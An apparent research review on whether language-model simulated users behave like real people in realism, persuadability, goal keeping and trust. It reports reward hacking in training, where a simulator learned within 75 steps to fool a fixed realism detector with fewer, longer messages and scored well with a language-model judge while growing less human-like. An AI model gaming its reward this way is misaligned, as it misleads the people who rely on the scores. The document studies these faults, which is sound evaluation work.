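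In the main test, 360 people read a user's history and chose which of two replies that user had written. The table gives the share of choices that went to the simulated reply. If nobody can tell the simulator from the real user, it should score 0.50.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward for similar content | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning, then the Turing reward | 0.57 | 0.50 |

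The similarity reward comes from HumanLM, a method that trains a simulator to match a user's hidden states. On Reddit, the Turing reward and the similarity reward both clearly improved on fine-tuning. On chat, fine-tuning alone had already reached the ideal score, and the Turing reward took the simulator past it, so that people picked the simulated reply more often than the real one. That is a success if the aim is to convince people, but it also means that, despite the cap, the simulated replies differed from real ones in some way that readers took as a sign of a human writer.

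The test also covered only one reply at a time, always after a real conversation, so it could not catch drift over several turns.

### Rewarding the task as well as the style

Gul and colleagues combined a reward for naturalness with rewards for staying on task. They had found that UserLM-8b conveyed only 64% of the details in its intents. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, starts from fine-tuning and then learns from whole conversations, with the reward

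r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its intent, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's detailed sub-goals that the simulator conveys. The simulator sees only a vaguer summary of these sub-goals, so it can't get full coverage by paraphrasing its instructions. Termination adds 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation once every sub-goal is covered and subtracts 0.2 if it ends too soon.

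The naturalness score is 1 if a small detector classifies the simulator's messages as real. When the detector was fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing fewer, longer messages. Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

A conversation counts as valid if it has no quality faults, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the sub-goals, and at least one of the three detectors classifies it as real. By this measure, 46% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 13% for UserLM-8b, 14% for the best earlier simulator and 80% for real conversations. UserLM-2.0's rate fell as tasks got harder, from 91% for intents with one sub-goal to 13% for those with seven.

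UserLM-2.0 improved on the fine-tuned model it started from, which scored 28%, mostly by staying on task. The share of conversations that a detector classified as real rose only from 68% to 72%. A second detector, trained specifically to recognise UserLM-2.0, gave its conversations an average 9% chance of being real, compared with 25% for the starting model's.

These experiments also raise a doubt about Turing rewards. When Gul and colleagues replaced the detector used in training with a language-model judge that compared simulated conversations with real ones, a detector classified only 24.5% of the resulting conversations as human, compared with 42% when there was no reward for naturalness. Their judge scored whole conversations without the user's earlier history and had no cap on its score, so this was not a direct test of the Turing method. But it shows that a simulator can learn to score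 well with a language-model judge while becoming easier to tell from people.

The retrained detector receives the intent and the user's messages but none of the assistant's, because differences in style between assistants would otherwise be enough to identify every simulated conversation. It therefore has little information about whether a user reacted to a particular reply as a person would.

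## Are simulated users too easily persuaded?

Language models that play users tend to change their minds more readily than people do, but this is probably easier to correct than their other faults. Some give way when a persuader merely repeats a claim, and others argue against the opinion they have just expressed. A simulated user can therefore change its mind as often as people do and still respond to the wrong arguments.

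### How people's beliefs move in a conversation

Moore and colleagues collected their belief trajectories on a web platform called PersuasionTrace, where people in the United States discussed a claim with GPT-5. GPT-5 argued for the claim if a person's first rating was 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. Its messages could be at most 300 characters long, and its instructions allowed it to lie. Nine other people rated a claim but discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. GPT-5 moved people's ratings significantly further when it argued about the claim itself.

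The clearest trajectories come from 84 people who all discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid". A clustering program divided them into a group of 44 who barely moved, ending on average 4 points closer to GPT-5's side, and a group of 40 who ended 44 points closer on average. The second group shifted a long way early on, then moved partly back and settled.

The average over all 84 people is about 23 points, so a simulator in which everyone moved 23 points would match the mean but resemble neither group. The division is rougher than it seems, because Moore and colleagues set the program to find two groups, and they note that the groups differ mainly in how far people moved. People who had agreed strongly with the claim at the start were more likely to be in the group that shifted, but they also had more room to move, because GPT-5 was trying to lower their agreement.

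In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with GPT-4o changed the political opinions of UK adults, and 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

How persuadable people appear also depends on the measure. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no questions about policy, such as whether to tax fatty foods. Participants changed between 18% and 24% of their answers, whether they talked with a person or a bot or read a paragraph from either. A rating from 0 to 100 can move without any answer changing from yes to no, so researchers have to give people and models the same task to find out whether simulated users are too easily persuaded.

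### Models and people on the same topics

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compares how easily language models persuade real and simulated people. The models tried to reverse opinions on nine topics, including nuclear power and a ban on disposable plastics, in separate conversations with 8,913 real people and with simulated people played by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The simulated people's starting opinions followed the same distribution as the real people's. On a scale from 1 to 10, the simulated people moved 2.78 points on average and the real people 2.05. The models succeeded in 76% of conversations with simulated people and 51% of those with real people.

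The report suggests that models could still stand in for people if researchers corrected for this difference, but its results show that a single correction would not be enough. Of the nine persuaders tested on both real and simulated people, Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first with both groups and Qwen 2.5 72B ranked last with both. GPT-4o, however, ranked eighth with real people, succeeding 43.5% of the time, and second with simulated people, succeeding 89.5% of the time. Subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score would still leave it second. The same model, o4-mini, played every simulated person, so another model might have produced a different order.

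Language models also change their stance under persuasion when they are not playing a person. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people considered controversial topics, and most of these participants did so by debating a chatbot. The people's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's stance moved substantially towards theirs. An assistant that moves towards its user's view is likely to move towards a persuader's view when it plays the user.

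A persona can delay persuasion. In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025), the prompt made some simulated people hard to persuade and others easy. At first, the resistant ones became less willing to cut back on meat, as real people sometimes do when they feel pushed. But with every model in the study, their willingness began to rise after about three rounds.

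### A simulated user with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues tried to control how simulated users' beliefs change by handling the changes outside the language model. Their simulator stores these beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of statements with probabilities, joined by arrows that show how the truth of one affects the probability of another.

Each of the 27 claims had its own network. A language model first proposed four beliefs that might explain why people disagree about the claim, and drew the network's arrows. For the claim about social media, one belief was that algorithmic feeds shorten people's attention spans, and another was that teaching digital literacy offsets the harm. A second language model then estimated how likely a random American adult would be to give each combination of true and false answers, and these estimates set the network's probabilities. A clean-up step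 then removed unusable arrows and beliefs, leaving an average of 3.45 beliefs per network.

When a message arrives, a language model splits it into at most five claims. It gives each claim a direction p, from 0 (against the persuader's goal) to 1 (for it), and a relevance r to each belief in the network. It also scores how far the claim appeals to logic, to emotion and to the speaker's authority. Each simulated person responds to only one of these appeals, and weighting the scores by this sensitivity gives the claim's force, φ.

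The network then updates its beliefs. For each claim and each belief it bears on, the program computes

f = (φ / 3) × r and u = 2(p − 0.5)

and from these a multiplier:

1 + f·u if u is positive, or 1 / (1 + f·|u|) if u is negative

For every combination in which the belief is true, it multiplies the probability by this number. It then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1 again.

For example, a small network might contain the belief that feeds shorten attention spans and the claim that social media make people stupid. The claim has a probability of 0.66 if the belief is true and 0.34 if it is false, and the simulated person initially gives both a probability of 0.5. The persuader describes a study of attention spans, with φ = 0.9, r = 1 and p = 0.9. This gives f = 0.3, u = 0.8 and a multiplier of 1.24.

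| Belief | Claim | Before | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.33 | 0.409 | 0.365 |
| True | False | 0.17 | 0.211 | 0.188 |
| False | True | 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| False | False | 0.33 | 0.330 | 0.295 |

If we add up the rows in which each is true, the probability of the belief about attention spans rises from 0.50 to 0.55, while the probability of the claim rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. The study is direct evidence about attention spans and affects the claim only through that belief.

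Finally, a language model writes the reply. Its prompt contains the updated probabilities, the person's sensitivities and the claims from the persuader's message. The model has to concede or resist based on these, keep the reply short and not mention the numbers.

### Bare repetition and mirrored arguments

Moore and colleagues compared this Bayesian simulator with two simpler ones. The plain simulator is a language model prompted to reply as the participant and then rate its agreement with the claim on a scale from 0 to 1. The informed simulator's prompt also lists the beliefs from the network, and the model reports a number for each, but no separate program updates them. All three simulators start from a given initial rating.

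| Test | Plain | Informed | Bayesian | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra movement under bare repetition | +0.076 | +0.098 | −0.069 | – |
| Gap between arguing for and against | 0.154 | 0.236 | 0.077 | – |
| Human-likeness, scored by a language model (0–100) | 64.7 | 64.2 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| Error in replaying particular people | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.143 | 0.151 |

To test bare repetition, Moore and colleagues used a naive persuader that sends the same sentence at every turn, stating that the proposition is true or that it is false, followed by the proposition. They compared how far each simulator moved under this persuader with how far it moved under GPT-5. The plain and informed simulators moved further for the repeated sentence than for GPT-5's arguments, but the Bayesian simulator moved less.

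Their most extreme example concerns the claim that governments should have the right to censor the internet. The plain simulator started at 0.0273 and moved only to 0.0300 after a conversation with GPT-5, so the arguments had almost no effect. When the persuader only repeated its one sentence, the simulator went from 0.0273 to 0.9200. The extra movement in this case is 0.89, out of a possible 1.

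However, this example may not show persuasion. Moore and colleagues list it as a case in which the persuader opposed the claim. If the figures measure agreement with the claim, the simulator came to support censorship after the persuader kept denying the claim, perhaps because it reported its agreement with the persuader's sentence instead. If they measure agreement with the persuader's side, repetition did persuade the simulator. The simulator had no reason to change its mind in either case, but both would add to the score because the test measures how much agreement changes, regardless of direction.

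The test of mirrored arguments runs a simulator twice, for example starting at 0.01 with a persuader arguing for a claim, and then at 0.99 with a persuader arguing against it. The score is the difference between the two movements, averaged over 54 pairs. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, the informed simulator moved from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued in favour, but stayed at 0.99 when GPT-5 argued against. The Bayesian simulator had the smallest average difference. But people may also be easier to move in one direction, especially if one side has better arguments, and there is no human score for comparison.

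These faults change which persuader appears best. Moore and colleagues ran the naive persuader and five leading language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, against each simulator. The naive persuader came second of six with the plain simulator and first with the informed one, but last with the Bayesian one. They had no ranking from real people, so they cannot show that the Bayesian order is right. Still, it would be surprising if people found one repeated sentence more convincing than the arguments of four or five leading models. An assistant trained to persuade the plain simulator might learn to do so without giving arguments.

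### How much of the advantage is built in?

The Bayesian simulator resists repetition largely by design. When the language model scores a message's appeal to logic, its instructions exclude opinions stated without explanation. A bare assertion also contains no emotion or claim to authority, so its force φ is close to 0, the multiplier is close to 1 and the beliefs barely change. The update rule is also symmetric, since the multiplier for a claim against a belief is 1 divided by the multiplier for an equally strong claim in its favour. The two tests show that the design works as intended, but no person talked with the naive persuader, so we don't know how far people's ratings would have moved.

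Some of the 17-point difference in human-likeness scores may reflect better writing rather than more realistic beliefs. GPT-5.4 assigned the scores after reading both the simulated person's messages and the ratings after each turn. The Bayesian simulator's prompt contains detailed advice on how to write, including when to push back and what questions to ask, while the plain simulator's prompt has none. Gul and colleagues' training experiments also showed that a high score from a language-model judge is weak evidence in general.

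The replay test comes closest to measuring whether a simulator predicts individuals. Moore and colleagues asked the 84 people who discussed social media about each related belief in the network, before and after the conversation. They then gave each simulator a real person's starting beliefs and compared its final beliefs with the person's. The average errors were 0.1429 for the Bayesian simulator, 0.1450 for the informed one and 0.1454 for the plain one, so the simulators differed by at most a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Predicting a person from other people who had started with similar beliefs gave a slightly larger error than any of the simulators, 0.1507. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal.

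In the replay of this one claim, the plain simulator ended about as close to individual people as the Bayesian simulator did, but on the 27 claims it was much more responsive to empty repetition. A developer who tested simulated users only with competent persuaders could easily miss this fault.

The Bayesian network also has practical limits. Each claim needs a new network, and the beliefs a language model proposes for it may not be the ones that matter to a particular person. The network leaves out trust in the speaker and the feeling that an argument threatens one's identity. The human group that shifted later moved partway back. Because only the persuader's messages change the network, it would reproduce that return only if later messages happened to push the other way.

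### Simulated users that resist too much

Some simulated users push back more than people do. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) selected WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's stated opinion. Several language models then wrote the user's next message. A language-model judge counted a real or simulated message as pushback if it doubted or disputed what the assistant had written, or insisted on the user's own position.

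Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge from the assistant and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back more often than real users did, and at the same rate (27.1%) in both cases.

The correctness of the assistant's position, as rated by a language-model judge, did make a difference. When the assistant endorsed an opinion that the judge considered incorrect, 12% of real users pushed back, compared with 58% of Luna's messages. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the event horizon. The real user repeated the argument. Luna, playing the same user, objected that the infinite delay was only an effect of the chosen coordinates, which contradicted the opinion it was supposed to hold.

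Huang suggests that Luna reacts like an expert checking facts. An instruction to use only knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, partly helped. Luna's pushback against endorsements of incorrect opinions fell from 57% to 41%, but its pushback against challenges that the judge considered wrong hardly changed, from 54% to 52%.

Other models had different faults. Claude Opus 5.5 responded to agreement and disagreement much as people do, but it pushed back after 43% of challenges, compared with 21% for the real users in the same conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back after only 13.5%. These figures depend heavily on language-model judges. The judge of correctness came from the same model family as Luna, so Luna was also likely to reject opinions that the judge marked incorrect.

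A simulated person can also be too rational. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal has three effects, and the target doesn't know four of the nine. The target should choose the persuader's proposal if the persuader reveals only two particular effects, but a different one if the persuader reveals all four. One target was a scripted program that believed every fact it was told, ignored rhetoric, and always picked the proposal that best fitted its assigned values and the facts it knew.

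OpenAI's o3 persuaded this program in 6% of the games where it had to ask questions to find out the target's values and knowledge. When people played the target, with values assigned in the same way, o3 succeeded in 51% of games. Human persuaders succeeded in 29% of games with the program and 34% with people. Testing only with the program would have made o3 look like a poor persuader, even though it persuaded people at least as well as the human persuaders did.

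People were not very good at playing a rational target, even before anyone tried to persuade them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues discarded 182 of 413 games because the human target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values. The 51% is a rough estimate because it comes from only the 43 games that remained in that condition.

Simulated users can be both too willing and too resistant within one set of conversations. Chen found that simulated customers of the matchmaking service failed to become less willing in the specific cases where the real customer did, but were not uniformly too agreeable. An instruction to resist more would also affect simulations of customers who really were warming to the proposal.

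### Which arguments change a mind?

To separate the amount of persuasion from the reasons for it, researchers need to know which arguments changed real people's minds. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post opinions for others to challenge and award a delta symbol to replies that change their view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight language models played the person who wrote the post and judged each reply separately.

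Chen and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the models and the people. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, so the models were right about 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed with one another much more than with the people.

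The task was hard because the models had no information about the person beyond the post. A human reader might also have struggled to predict the outcome. Some people may also have changed their minds later in a discussion, after a reply labeled unsuccessful in the data. But the models' errors were systematic. The table gives odds ratios for several features of the text. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was associated with a changed mind, and a ratio below 1 means that it was associated with an unchanged one. An asterisk marks associations too weak to distinguish from chance.

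| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply shares fewer words with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03* | 0.90 |
| Post uses "I" and "my" | 0.99* | 1.16 |
| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Long replies with links were more likely to persuade both people and models. The two differed most clearly in their response to new material, which made replies more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. The models were also much harder to persuade when the original post was long. A long prompt describing a simulated user's opinion might therefore make that user harder to persuade merely because of the prompt's length.

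Appeals to emotion and authority also affected people and models differently. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of people and 24% of models, although there were only about 60 such replies. Replies that added the writer's credentials or experience to other appeals persuaded models more often than people. Those that combined logic, emotion and credibility, for example, persuaded 57% of people and 66% of models. Moore and colleagues found a related pattern in their own conversations and in 750 earlier debates, where people's beliefs moved less the more a persuader relied on its own authority. Neither study varied the appeals at random, so other differences between the messages could explain some of these results.

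The eight models were not consistently too easy or too hard to persuade. When playing the poster, GLM-4.7 accepted about a third of the replies and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite about 80%, while the real posters accepted 50%. MiniMax-M2.5 accepted almost exactly 50%, but it misjudged 43.5% of the replies, rejecting many that had persuaded the real posters and accepting about as many that had not.

Chen and colleagues also had each model predict, as an observer, whether the reply would change the poster's mind, instead of playing the poster. This made all eight models more resistant to persuasion and brought their responses to most features of the text somewhat closer to people's. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite now predicted that about 20% of replies would succeed, down from 80%, but its error rate barely changed, from 46% to 47%. A designer can therefore change how easily a simulated user is persuaded by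 rewording the prompt. It is harder to make the simulated user change its mind for the same reasons people do, and matching the average amount of persuasion doesn't show that it does.

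## Do simulated users keep and change goals as people do?

Language models that play users often lose part of the goal in their instructions, and designers can reduce this by tracking the goal outside the model. Getting a simulated user to change its goal when a person would is much harder, and few tests distinguish such a change from a mistake.

### Losing, disclosing and revising a goal

Suppose a simulated user is instructed to look for a dairy-free, strawberry-flavoured protein powder for at most $45, in a scenario adapted from *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel assistants. If she accepts a whey powder although nothing in the conversation has made dairy acceptable to her, she has lost part of her goal. If she mentions strawberry only when the assistant asks about flavour, she is disclosing a goal that hasn't changed. If she learns that the strawberry powders contain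 a sweetener she dislikes and asks for an unflavoured one instead, she has revised her goal.

*Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal test for part of this distinction. It studies requests for data from a database and represents each request as a set of commitments. The user has revised the request if at least one earlier commitment is missing from the new set. A shopper who goes from {dairy-free, strawberry} to {dairy-free, strawberry, at most $45} has only disclosed more, because she has removed nothing. If she goes to {dairy-free, unflavoured} instead, she has revised her request, because she has removed strawberry. But accepting whey also removes a commitment, dairy-free, so telling goal loss from revision requires knowing why the commitment disappeared.

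### How often do simulated users lose their goals?

In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) read about 50 conversations in which two small language models played customers, and sorted the models' failures into five types.

| Failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting or confusing part of the goal | 33% | Returning two items instead of returning one and exchanging the other |
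| Contradicting the instructions | 23% | Inventing credit card details that the customer doesn't have |
| Ending at the wrong time | 21% | Leaving before the assistant has replied |
| Running out of turns | 12% | Reaching the limit before booking every flight |
| Fixating on one part | 11% | Pressing an impossible request instead of moving on |

A goal-state tracker counts failures automatically. Before the conversation, GPT-4o splits the simulated user's instructions into tasks, requirements, preferences, facts about the user and rules of behaviour. After each exchange, another language model updates the status of every part. For example, a simulated customer must return a lamp, exchange a kettle and reveal little about herself. Both tasks start as "incomplete" and the rule as "aligned". When the assistant accepts the lamp, that task becomes "complete". If the shop has no other kettle, the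 exchange becomes "attempted", which counts as a success because the customer did her part. If she then describes her divorce, the rule becomes "misaligned" and stays so for the rest of the conversation.

Across three sets of tasks, five prompted models ended with an average of 61% to 91% of the parts in a successful state. Most failures were in how the customers behaved rather than in what they asked for. On retail tasks, the simulated customers completed or attempted at least 96% of their tasks but kept only 37% to 46% of their rules of behaviour. The figures for rules are also the least reliable, since human annotators agreed with the tracker on 73% of rule statuses, compared with 91% of task statuses.

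The tracker can also guide the simulator, which then receives the latest statuses before it writes each message. This raised average success by up to 5.4 percentage points, but on a set of deliberately difficult goals, Gemma 3 27B's success rate fell from 83.0% to 73.9%. Mehri and colleagues then trained two small models on 1,000 conversations that included written reasoning about the statuses, and afterwards used reinforcement learning to reward messages that satisfied the tracker. The largest gain was 14.1 points, from 61.3% to 75.4% on the difficult goals, but the same model gained only 1.2 points on retail tasks. Because the tracker supplied both the reward and the final score, some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy the tracker.

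### ARGUS puts the agenda back

Zheng and colleagues argue that a language model makes mistakes when it has to rewrite a description of the whole goal at every turn. In ARGUS, the model instead uses four operations to edit a stack of pending items, as in the agenda-based simulators of the 2000s. If the assistant asks for an order number, the model pushes "give the order number" onto the stack, and pops it after giving the number. If the kettle is out of stock and the instructions include a refund as the fallback, the model modifies the pending item from an exchange to a refund. When nothing needs to change, it waits. A second call to the model then writes the message, given the whole stack.

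The main measure is a behaviour score from 0 to 100. A language-model judge checks each conversation for faithfulness to the instructions, obedience to rules, progress towards the goal, and format. A conversation must pass every check in an area to pass that area. The score is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates, so one weak area lowers it sharply. The table shows the scores when Gemma 3 27B simulated the user, with the assistant's task success rate in brackets.

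| Tasks | Plain prompt | 2025 tracker | ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 68.1 (32.6%) | 74.7 (41.8%) | 85.6 (53.8%) |
| Airline | 72.2 (45.2%) | 73.1 (28.0%) | 80.9 (40.4%) |
| Bookings (MultiWOZ) | 83.4 (52.7%) | 69.0 (55.5%) | 84.4 (57.0%) |

ARGUS scored highest on behaviour in all three rows, though only barely on bookings. On airline tasks, the assistant succeeded less often with ARGUS than with the plain prompt. This needn't count against ARGUS, because a simulated user can help an assistant by breaking its instructions, for instance by revealing information early or giving in when the assistant struggles. On retail tasks, simulated users broke at least one rule in 34% of the assistants' successes with ARGUS, compared with 48% to 61% with the other methods.

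ARGUS roughly halved the rate of violated constraints on retail tasks, to 22%. It hardly reduced simulated users' errors in following conditional instructions ("if this happens, do that"), which are the closest ARGUS comes to letting a goal change. The error rate on these instructions was 11.7%, compared with 12.6% to 14.7% for the other methods.

### Holding back what the user already wants

In *AcCoRD*, GPT-5.1 plays the shopper, and its prompt contains a rule for revealing each preference. For example, the shopper gives her preferred flavour only if the assistant asks. She would settle for vanilla, but admits this only after hearing that strawberry is unavailable. She wants a pack of 19 servings, but says so only if the assistant mentions that size. A second call to a language model checks each reply and requests a new one if the reply breaks these rules.

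The best assistant in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met every preference in only 26% to 29% of the shopping scenarios, depending on its prompt. With its standard prompt, it scored 0.80 out of 1 on preferences it could discover by asking, but 0.23 on those the shopper revealed only after the assistant mentioned the feature, such as the pack size.

*AcCoRD* treats the pack size as a preference that forms during the conversation, but the simulator already has an instruction to express it when a cue appears. The designers chose a product first and derived the shopper's wishes from it, so the simulated shopper is supposed to want 19 servings whatever reason the assistant gives for buying that size.

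People sometimes have no preference to disclose. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could answer, or say they were unsure and request examples or a technical explanation. Every participant was unsure at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

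Saracay and colleagues built a simulated shopper on this basis. She starts with few preferences and gains more when the assistant provides the right kind of help. But the product she is meant to choose fixes all her preferences in advance. Once she discovers a preference, such as one about fabric, she never changes or drops it. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be less stable.

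Simulated users tend to ask for too much at once unless they have rules for holding back. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 146 people with simulated users on four kinds of planning task. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often requested a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The study can't show how often people change their goals, because participants had to keep strictly to the requirements they received.

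Simulated users whose profiles are built from finished conversations can start with goals that the real users formed only during those conversations. Zhou and colleagues describe a real user who asked for a female voice for a voice assistant, accepted a Colombian one, had problems with it, and then requested a faster Mexican voice. The simulated user requested a faster Mexican voice straight away. In another case, the simulated user's profile listed particular speech models as the user's requirements, although the assistant had suggested them.

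### Customers who lose interest

A user with an assigned goal cannot decide against it, so Chen studied customers deciding whether to spend their own money. In 2,790 conversations, an AI sales agent talked with parents seeking a match for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment. Chen cut the buyers' conversations at payment so that later messages could not reveal the outcome.

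Chen selected 374 conversations from these, about half with buyers. At up to three points in each real conversation, a Claude model given the customer's profile wrote the customer's next message. A language model then labelled the real and simulated messages as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The bias is the simulated message's label minus the real message's label. If the real customer wrote "Busy" and the simulated one asked "How much?", the labels were 0 and 3, so the bias was +3.

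| Label | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The average bias was +0.40 for non-buyers and +0.09 for buyers, a gap of 0.30. For non-buyers, the simulator mostly replaced refusals with interest. It did not add purchases, since 4.3% of both their real and simulated messages were labelled "deciding". The gap was similar when a DeepSeek model played the customers (0.33) or assigned the labels (0.35), but no people checked the labels.

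Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. The bias fell to +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, so the gap between the two groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the simulator learned to act uninterested but not which customers should act that way.

However, even a perfect simulator would show a gap on this measure, because it can't know who will eventually buy. Suppose many customers have had identical conversations so far. Half will buy, and their next messages average 2.2; the other half won't, and theirs average 1.8. A simulator that reproduced the whole group exactly would average 2.0 for both halves, a bias of −0.2 for buyers and +0.2 for non-buyers. Chen's results after the extra instruction look much like this, so the remaining gap may partly reflect information that no simulator could have had.

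The overall bias is stronger evidence. Without the extra instruction, it was +0.24 across both groups, while a perfect simulator would score close to 0. The response to sales pitches doesn't depend on knowing the outcome either. After a pitch, 45% of real customers' messages showed them considering the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated customers' messages. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% for real customers and 4.7% for simulated ones. An assistant trained on these simulated customers would learn to pitch too much.

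The simulator in this study had no assigned goal and still did not lose interest as people do, so removing the goal from the prompt is not enough to produce that loss of interest.

### Does a fixed goal prevent a real change of mind?

The 2025 tracker has no status for a task that the user gave up for a good reason. If the hiker learns about the snow and asks for a mountain hut instead, her task of buying a tent stays incomplete, and a simulator trained on the tracker's rewards would have an incentive to keep asking for tents. ARGUS can modify a pending task, but only under conditions already in the goal.

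Other benchmarks script the goal change itself. In *AgentChangeBench* (2025), the simulated user has an ordered list of goals and moves to the next one after, for example, four messages or when the assistant asks whether there is anything else. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) adds, deletes or replaces parts of a goal in a sequence fixed beforehand. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), an assistant's question can prompt the user to reconsider, but a program picks the new goal from a prepared set of alternatives, and the language model only puts it into words. Such scripts can test whether an assistant notices a change but can't predict when a person would make one.

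Keeping the simulated user's goal fixed is a reasonable compromise when testing a returns desk, because scoring the outcome requires a known goal. It is a poor fit for testing an assistant that gives advice, since good advice sometimes changes what people want.

Measures of fidelity can also penalise legitimate changes. In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, a beginner asked for help starting a YouTube channel but had no topic yet. The real user heard the assistant's ideas and chose alternate history, while the simulated user, talking to a different assistant, chose internet mysteries. The judge classified this as a major departure from the original goal, even though the opening request named neither topic and a real person who heard different ideas might also have chosen differently. The verdict of goal loss is easier to defend for a simulated user who wanted an app for free calls and, when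 the assistant couldn't build it, asked for a calculator, because nothing about that failure explains why the user would want a calculator instead.

An experiment could distinguish goal loss from revision by giving the simulated user a reason to change her goal in only some runs. A researcher could run the hiker's conversation many times up to the same point, then have the assistant mention the snow in half of the runs and an irrelevant fact in the others. If the simulated hiker abandons the tent equally often in both halves, she is losing her goal, whereas if she abandons it mainly after hearing about the snow, she is revising it, though perhaps more or less readily than people do.

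To find out how readily people change their goals, researchers would have to run the same experiment with people who bring their own. Ordinary logs aren't enough. Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaForge*, found that users explicitly corrected the assistant in 39% of real sessions with more than one user message, but users can correct an assistant without changing their goals. Participants would have to state privately, before the conversation and after each turn, what they wanted and why. If a participant's first statement included a preference, mentioning it later would be disclosure rather than a change of goal. Testing many people at the same point in the same conversation would also show how much their decisions vary, and therefore how large a gap would remain on Chen's measure even with a perfect simulator.

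## Do simulated users gain and lose trust as people do?

In comparisons so far, simulated users have reproduced human trust poorly. Most accept confident answers far less often than people do, and prompted simulators stay polite and patient with a bad assistant. The closest comparison covers only single decisions, so it can't show whether a simulated user's trust falls after an error the way a person's does.

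Trust in an assistant can mean stated trust (what people say about it), reliance (using its answers without checking them), or patience (willingness to continue with it when it is poor). A person can show one kind without the others. The hiker who caught the assistant in an error about the mountain hut might rate it as unreliable and still follow its advice on boots. Or she might check every claim but continue the conversation because she has nobody else to ask. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) notes that people may report distrust of an AI system while still relying on its output.

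### How people treat an assistant that keeps being wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student's group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, and the researchers counted how often students switched.

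Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but got no feedback in the second. Both ended with a question the student was unsure about. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and ended with the question the student was most confidently right about, so everyone who switched gave up a correct answer.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
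|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsure) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (unsure) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (confident) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (confident) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, students' reliance depended on the assistant's record, but 61% of the unsure students still switched to the answer of an assistant they had just seen fail four times. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, and the 10-point gap in the last row could easily be due to chance.

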